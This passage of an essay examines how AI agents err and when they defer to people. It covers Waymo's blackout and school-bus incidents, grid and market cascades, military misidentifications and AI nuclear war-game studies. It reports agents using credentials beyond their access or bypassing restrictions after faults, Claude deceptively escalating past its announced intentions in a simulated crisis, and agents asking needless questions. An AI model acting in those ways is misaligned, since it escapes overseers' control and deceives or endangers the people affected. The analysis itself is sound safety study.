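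*DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 invented scenarios to compare what models say an agent should do with what they do as agents. Every model stopped to ask less often than it said an agent should in the same kind of case. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in their robot-arm experiments. Asking a model about hypothetical cases is therefore a poor way to find out how it will behave.

Anthropic's data on deployed agents are more encouraging. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

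Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask needless questions. An agent that asks more questions on complex tasks may still not ask more on dangerous ones. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine job when it lacked a working credential. This is a common reason for Claude Code to stop, but the agent looked for another credential instead.

### What deferring costs

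Each question takes up some of a person's attention, and people who get too many may start approving requests without reading them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a weaker AI system that can pass a task to a stronger one. The weaker system updates its estimate of success as it works and hands the task over when doing so has the higher expected value. In simulations, the method failed when the weaker system's confidence was poorly calibrated.

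*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers many agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and can answer at most one question per period. A question from one agent can therefore delay the others. When an agent has finished everything else it can do, whether it should search again for the missing information or ask the person depends on how many searches have already failed. Its best choice also depends on what the other agents need, which it may not know.

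Waymo's driverless cars encountered this problem on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

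In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the system became overloaded. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

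Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

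Such a system can fall behind quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been free to help San Francisco, each answer had taken a minute, and all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, the last would have waited about 12 minutes. It might then have met another dark signal a few blocks later. According to Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

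An unprecedented event is likely to make many agents ask for help at once, so deferring may do the most harm when agents most need it. Stopping is not always safe either. A car waiting for an answer does little harm on a quiet street but can do a lot if it blocks an ambulance. If the harm from deferring in the earlier example rises from 0.1 to 100, the threshold for acting falls from 99.9% to about 90%, so an agent facing a long queue should accept more risk. But if the potential loss from acting wrongly is a million, the threshold is still 99.99%, and the agent should usually keep waiting.

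Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark intersections with fewer checks. This gives the cars information they lacked and should help in another power cut, but it may not help in a different kind of emergency that raises a question nobody has prepared for. If someone marked the wrong region, every car there would have the same false information.

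### When the person is wrong too

A quick answer from a human can be worse than a slow one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing.

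The car had stopped in the right place and asked the right question. Senator Markey's office reports that every driverless car company it questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, and says this incident casts doubt on that claim. Overruling the worker would have been safer that morning. But the car asked because it was unsure, and if it had been sure enough to overrule the answer, it probably wouldn't have needed to ask. A cautious designer could make the car stay stopped whenever either it or the worker sees a possible danger, but this would block more streets.

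People can also share an agent's false belief, as Grigorev did when he approved the command that deleted his course platform. A grid operator working from the same incomplete maintenance log as the agent would need another source of information to catch the agent's mistake, such as the crew who last inspected the line, and enough time to consult it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, had only minutes to decide.

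## Mistakes in power grids and financial markets

People have less time to catch an agent's mistake when the damage spreads quickly. In power grids and financial markets, a local failure can spread widely within minutes.

When a power line fails, its load moves to the remaining lines at once. Suppose three parallel lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are carrying 240 between them. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it is damaged, cut off one of the overloaded lines, and the last line cannot carry 240 alone. Engineers call this a cascading failure. If the three lines had been carrying only 180, the other two would have carried 90 each after the first failure and stayed within their limits. Grid operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single line or generator.

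In a market, selling pressure spreads in a similar way. A large mistaken sell order pushes a price down. Other programs respond by selling too or by not buying, so the price falls further.

Official inquiries have examined three such failures in detail. In all three, people or programs acted on a false picture of a fast-moving system, though none involved a modern AI agent.

### The blackout of August 2003

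On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost track of its own grid:

1. At about 2:14 pm, the software that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. When its server failed, the system moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.
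2. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens repeated the last valid reading as a flat line. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 pm and believed they had fixed it. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.
3. Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. As power shifted to the remaining lines, the second failed at 88% and the third at 93%.
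4. Just before 4:06 pm a fourth major line disconnected. Within about six minutes, much of the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid and broken into isolated pieces.

The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. A neighbouring utility phoned them three times about a failing line, and an operator dismissed the first report as wrong or irrelevant.

The blackout left some parts of the United States without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

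### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share indices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary of the official inquiry by staff of the US securities and futures regulators. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and there were few buyers for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

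At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought the first batches and soon began reselling them. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 pm the high-speed traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The program finished in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using several methods that took account of price and time.

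At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, said its controls had worked as designed. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the timing of the recovery supports it.

A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were real. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the indices closed about 3% down.

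Waddell & Reed's choice of settings looks like an honest mistake, though perhaps a careless one on such a volatile day. Another possible cause of the crash was the London trader Navinder Sarao, whom US prosecutors later charged with adding to the selling pressure by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the loss happened.

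A technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so the server kept trading on orders it had already filled. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

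Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had recorded the limit but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

Knight's engineers then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they thought it was the cause. Those servers then began running the old function too. An agent called in to fix the fault could easily have made the same mistake.

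### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows quickly from another, with little slack for pausing or finding a substitute. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that each new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest.

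FirstEnergy's backup server, for example, was meant to keep the control room running, but it received the stalled program along with everything else and failed too.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Other critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow's two properties are too vague to test and that bad management explains most disasters.

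*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body responsible for grid reliability, supports the critics. It attributes the blackout to preventable actions and omissions by people and organisations, and says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line" serves no useful purpose. FirstEnergy's patrols had recorded overgrown trees in 2001 and 2002. Similarly, Knight could have had a second technician check the servers.

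Both sides seem partly right. Each lapse was easy to prevent, but the combinations were hard to foresee. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though never in that way. The disagreement matters for DeepMind's argument, which relies on safety engineering continuing to work. A utility that adopts agents can stay safe through discipline if the Berkeley researchers are right. But if Perrow is right, having one agent check another's work may catch some errors and also create new ways to fail.

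### What carries over to AI agents

Speed is the problem that carries over most directly to AI agents. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. An agent can also do damage before anyone understands what is happening, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Hidden state is a risk for AI agents too. Knight's dormant function resembles the old state file in Alexey Grigorev's Terraform folder, which changed what a familiar command would destroy. An agent is as vulnerable as a person to a broken alarm. An agent watching FirstEnergy's data feed would have seen no sign of trouble. The best evidence came by telephone, so an agent connected only to the control system would have missed it.

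Unlike AI agents, however, the trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules and could not check whether the result made sense. An agent might have read Knight's 97 emails, or noticed that a chart had been flat for half an hour. AI could also help operators interpret large numbers of warnings. At about 3 pm on the day of the blackout, the regional coordinator's software was showing several hundred violations of safety limits. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool for interpreting control room alarms, developed at a US national laboratory.

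The flexibility that lets an agent notice a problem also makes it harder to predict. Engineers could in principle have tested every function in Knight's router, but nobody can list everything an agent might try when it meets an obstacle. The agents in Jha and colleagues' study often responded to a harmless fault by bypassing a restriction, which would be dangerous in a control room.

### Advice and control in the grid

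As of late 2026, the AI agents that grid operators describe mostly give advice. For decades, relays have disconnected lines and fixed programs have adjusted power stations' output automatically, but operators have been much more cautious with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives staff recommendations in real time. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation published by the US energy regulator, covers agents that run grid planning software with a person involved, and predicts that the power sector will not accept black-box solutions.

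California has put agents into daily use. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described a pilot in which a language model would help staff check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Its suggestions would remain advisory, and operators would make the final decision. The system has since gone live, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it. His praise for the system therefore warrants some caution.

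California's grid operator receives more than 700 new outage requests a day for the large area of the western grid it oversees. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, or a little over three minutes each. Each night, the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, less than a second each, and flag anything unusual before the reviewers arrive.

This is close to DeepMind's example of a grid agent that doesn't know a line needs maintenance, except that a person makes the decision. How much protection the person provides depends on how they use the extra time. Khuhro describes human reviewers as a second line of defence against events that the AI misses. If reviewers study the flagged requests and approve the others with little scrutiny, the agents will in effect decide which requests get a proper review.

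Bad data could mislead the agents and the reviewers. Khuhro reports a warning from Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that stale data could lead to invalid answers and potentially cascading failures. Anderson's laboratory has designed agents that would test a proposed action by simulating what would happen if another part of the grid then failed. That should catch many poor recommendations, but a simulation that includes an out-of-service line as if it were working will also give the wrong answer.

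Operators limit agents' authority largely by choice. According to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither recommend nor prohibit its use. Choi lists several reasons for operators' reluctance, including extreme cases missing from the AI's training and doubts about how AI would fit the certification that NERC requires of human operators. Wilden found that utilities were also reluctant because they could not reconstruct what an AI system had done. These reasons may weaken as the tools improve.

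### Trading and payments

Financial firms have long let ordinary trading programs place orders without human approval, but they have been slower to give AI that freedom. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, so the fully autonomous share may well have grown. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse by reacting in the same way.

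Companies have begun to let agents spend money within limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign an instruction in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price, so an agent can buy something while the user is away. Such a cap limits each user's loss from an honest mistake, even if the agent is sure the purchase is a good one, but it doesn't limit the total loss if many agents make the same mistake.

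Some documented losses from agents' own business decisions have been very small. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a shop in its office for about a month, and the model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. PocketOS and its customers probably suffered more when their data was deleted, but the harm to them was still tiny compared with Knight's loss.

An AI agent could cause a failure like Knight's without having a trading account. Knight's failure began with a routine software installation, a task companies already give to coding agents. Waddell & Reed contributed to the flash crash by choosing a few settings on a standard program. A firm could truthfully tell its regulator that no AI agent makes its trades, even if an agent maintains its trading code.

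### How well the existing protections work

The three inquiries also show what each of the main safeguards can and cannot do.

| Protection | What it does | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity | Lets the grid survive the loss of one line | FirstEnergy lost three major lines in 36 minutes without realising that it had to adjust |
| Protective relays | Disconnect equipment before it is damaged | Each disconnection moved load to other lines |
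| Trading halts | Give people and programs time to reassess | The five-second halt covered futures but not individual shares |
| Position limits | Cap what one firm can lose | Knight's limit could not stop an order |

Protective relays and trading halts work no matter how confident an agent is in its mistake. In DeepMind's example, a relay would probably disconnect the line before it burned out, unless the relay was faulty or set for a line in better condition.

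Relays protect equipment but not the supply of electricity. In 2003, some treated heavy flow at low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected lines that had no fault. The trading firms' automatic pauses had the same weakness, because they protected each firm but left the market without buyers.

Spare capacity and position limits are easier for an agent to undermine. An agent rewarded for cutting a utility's costs may run lines closer to their limits in normal operation, and nothing will go wrong until a line fails. These protections also depend on companies applying them. US rules already required brokers to have controls that stopped excessive orders, but Knight broke those rules. Regulators tightened other safeguards after each crisis. The SEC introduced trading halts for individual S&P 500 shares after the flash crash, and the blackout inquiry called for mandatory reliability rules with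 substantial penalties.

### Could such losses reach severe harm?

None of the three events comes close to DeepMind's threshold of significantly harming humanity. The highest estimate of the blackout's US cost is $10 billion, which is 1% of the trillion dollars that Carlsmith suggested as a rough mark of high impact. Knight lost less than $500 million.

Financial errors are often reversible because exchanges can cancel trades, and one trader's loss is partly another's gain. The SEC found that Knight's errors gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. A mistake would do much more harm only if it spread from prices to lending or payments. If many banks' payment systems failed together for weeks, people would struggle to buy food. But central banks can lend to solvent banks, and banks can restore records, so a large but recoverable loss seems much more likely than a lasting catastrophe.

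A grid failure could do more harm, because water supplies, hospitals and payments all depend on electricity. The 2003 blackout lasted days rather than months largely because most of the equipment survived and operators could reconnect it. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. If an error destroyed many of them, or repeatedly disrupted attempts to restart the grid, the blackout could last long enough to kill a great many people.

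North America has several large grids with only limited connections between them, which offers some protection. The 2003 cascade stayed within the eastern grid. But if operators everywhere relied on the same agents, the same fault could appear in all of them at once and cause errors across several grids, even without electricity flowing between them. The relays would still normally protect the transformers. To cause a months-long blackout by mistake, agents would probably need the authority to change relay settings or direct the restart across several grids. California's agents, which advise on maintenance requests, have far less authority than that.

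## Mistakes in military decisions

Shah and colleagues think mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm, with two exceptions. One is military use, because it combines extreme stakes with strong competition. Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong target, whereas an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade and engineers can reconnect a grid. A utility can also keep AI away from dangerous equipment until it is reliable, but an armed force may feel unable to wait if it expects an enemy to use AI first.

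Suppose two rival countries are each considering an untested AI system with a 1% chance of starting a disastrous war by mistake. If only one country adopts it, that country's risk of defeat falls by 5 percentage points and its rival's rises by the same amount. If defeat is as bad as an accidental war, each country does better by adopting the system, whatever the other does. But once both have it, the advantage cancels out, and both face about a 2% risk of accidental war.

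Some officials openly accept more risk from AI in exchange for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

### From sensor to strike

A ship's decision to fire at an aircraft goes through five steps. A false belief can enter at any of the first four, and time pressure weakens the check that might catch it:

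1. Sensors detect something. A faulty sensor may report an object that isn't there, and the crew may have no time to compare it with another sensor.
2. Software or an operator classifies the object as civilian, friendly or hostile. Waiting often helps, because an aircraft's later movements may rule out a wrong answer.
3. An officer or an AI agent recommends a response. If an 80% chance that the aircraft is hostile reaches this step as the single word "hostile", the doubt disappears.
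4. A commander approves or refuses. With a minute to decide, the commander can do little more than judge how far to trust the recommendation.
5. The weapon fires, and correcting the belief no longer helps.

An AI agent that classified objects and recommended responses could largely determine whom a ship fired at, even if a person approved every shot.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

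The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded accurate data. The crew misread or overlooked it:

- The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. An operator picked up an identification code linked to F-14s and attached it to the airliner. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still querying the airport after the airliner had left.
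- A sailor checked the flight schedule and reported no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.
- An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the crew kept treating it as an F-14.
- Shortly before the captain fired, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, and the operator's own display should have shown this.

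The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

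Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a story he already believed, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". This resembles the "biased reasoning" that Anthropic found in some Claude models.

The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. But the equipment was also partly at fault. Its large display could not show altitude in real time, and the setting that controlled where it checked for identification codes did not follow the aircraft automatically. The Navy was investigating its own officers and found none of them culpable, so its judgement of their conduct deserves some caution. The finding that they misread the altitude is more reliable because it rests on the ship's recordings.

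### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down incoming missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people after an initial software error.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the error and why nobody corrected it. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed without the airmen knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification check,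 and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The US and British inquiries emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training and the procedures themselves. The British account is more useful for prevention, because transponders will sometimes fail and a battery needs some other way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

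In the other shooting, a Patriot computer classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation attributed the pilot's death to operators at two batteries.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the cause further back. Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley blames "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators without checking that they can handle it. He adds that operators mostly did what the Army had trained them to do.

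The software's task was also harder than it looked, because enemy missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. A system that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had practised mainly against heavy missile attacks would not expect this. In reality, two of the 11 US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system.

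### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. They had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and radar had not confirmed the launches. He wasn't certain, but on that basis he reported the warning as a false alarm.

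The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may overstate his part. Soviet planning relied mainly on surviving an attack and then retaliating, not on launching as soon as a warning arrived, so several other people would also have had to make mistakes for a war to start. The danger was still real. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union, at its arsenal's peak, had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice.

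A faulty computer chip also caused false alarms in the United States in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) warns that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment of a crisis is right. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with the lack of radar confirmation. If an AI system had merged all the evidence into one confident assessment, he might never have seen the disagreement, though a better system could have pointed it out to him.

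| Case | Machine error | Human error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None in the recorded data, though the displays were poorly designed | Attached a military code to an airliner and reported a climb as a descent | 290 deaths |
| Tornado | Classified the aircraft as a missile after its transponder failed | Set broad criteria, left out codes and trained crews to trust the system | Two deaths |
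| F/A-18 | Classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile | Accepted the classification | One death |
| Petrov | Reported launches that had not happened | None by Petrov, who rejected the warning | No attack |

Putting a person in charge is therefore not enough. The captain of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the machine's data, and the Patriot crews to doubt theirs, but they all needed a way to tell whether the data was reliable and enough time to use it.

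None of these events came close to severe harm. A similar mistake could do far more damage if an adversary mistook it for a deliberate attack and retaliated, which is one reason researchers have tested how AI models behave in a crisis.

### AI models in simulated crises

In an influential early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries and choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date.

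*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

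Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in 95% of the games. Using nuclear weapons was less common but still frequent. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least the stated level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
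| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. In the only deliberate one, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

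No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

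### Mistake, strategy or values

Much of this escalation was not an honest mistake. Claude built trust by keeping its word when the stakes were low, then often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Better information would not have changed this policy, because it was working: Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models. An objection to the policy is therefore an objection to the model's strategy or values, or to the goal the game set.

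Other moves did depend on false beliefs. One turn before a deadline, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini once predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched its expanded nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

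The accident rule could also lead to an honest mistake. Only the player whose action had changed knew that the change was accidental. Its opponent saw a more severe attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate, much as a government would if an AI system fired at the wrong aircraft.

The rates may well differ in a real crisis. The models faced no real deaths, had no advisers or allies to restrain them, and may have treated nuclear war as a move in a game that somebody had to win. The set-up also gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader. No people played the same games, so it is hard to tell how much the rules encouraged escalation. Each model played a side only 14 times, so a single result changes its rate by about 7 percentage points.

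Instructions can also make a large difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an existing war game, and argues that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging for planners who use AI to explore options, but such changes offer less protection against false beliefs. A model told to avoid escalation may still wrongly conclude that an enemy attack has already begun.

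### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance.

The wording concerns the decision itself, so a country could keep this promise while letting an AI system classify a satellite signal as an attack and recommend a response, as long as a leader gave the order. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. That would cover earlier steps, such as the satellite detection that produced the false warning in Petrov's case. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

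US rules for other weapons are looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. It does require designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing and, for many systems, a review by senior officials. Some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, which is roughly the work the Patriot crews were doing in 2003, do not need that review if a person supervises them.

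### Whether the models are reliable enough

In February 2026, these rules became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was using Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Because this argument is about mistakes, it would apply even to a model whose goals exactly matched its commander's.

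The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a supplier set the limits. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning concerns control of the models rather than their error rate.

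Anthropic has the stronger argument on reliability so far, because Rabanser and colleagues measured inconsistency in AI agents. But they did not test weapons, and human crews make mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending, an error that an automated system using the ship's altitude data would not have made.

A fair test would compare the error rates of people and AI in the same conditions, including rare and confusing ones. Showing that a system wrongly fires in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 engagements without an error, by the 3/n rule. US Patriot batteries had 11 engagements in the whole invasion of Iraq, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations.

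## Mistakes in scientific and AI safety research

Scientific research is the other setting in which Shah and colleagues think a mistake could cause severe harm, because an agent might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Safety engineering offers less protection here, because engineers build safeguards against hazards they know about.

### Mirror life

DeepMind's example is mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Nobody has created one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that the harm could be irreversible. They did not expect containment or countermeasures to be enough, and recommended against creating such organisms without compelling evidence that they would not pose extraordinary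 dangers.

Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the risks were serious. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and evolution as well as synthetic biology, and much of the danger was in what would happen outside the laboratory. An agent whose only task was to build a mirror cell might do excellent work and never consider immunology, ecology or evolution.

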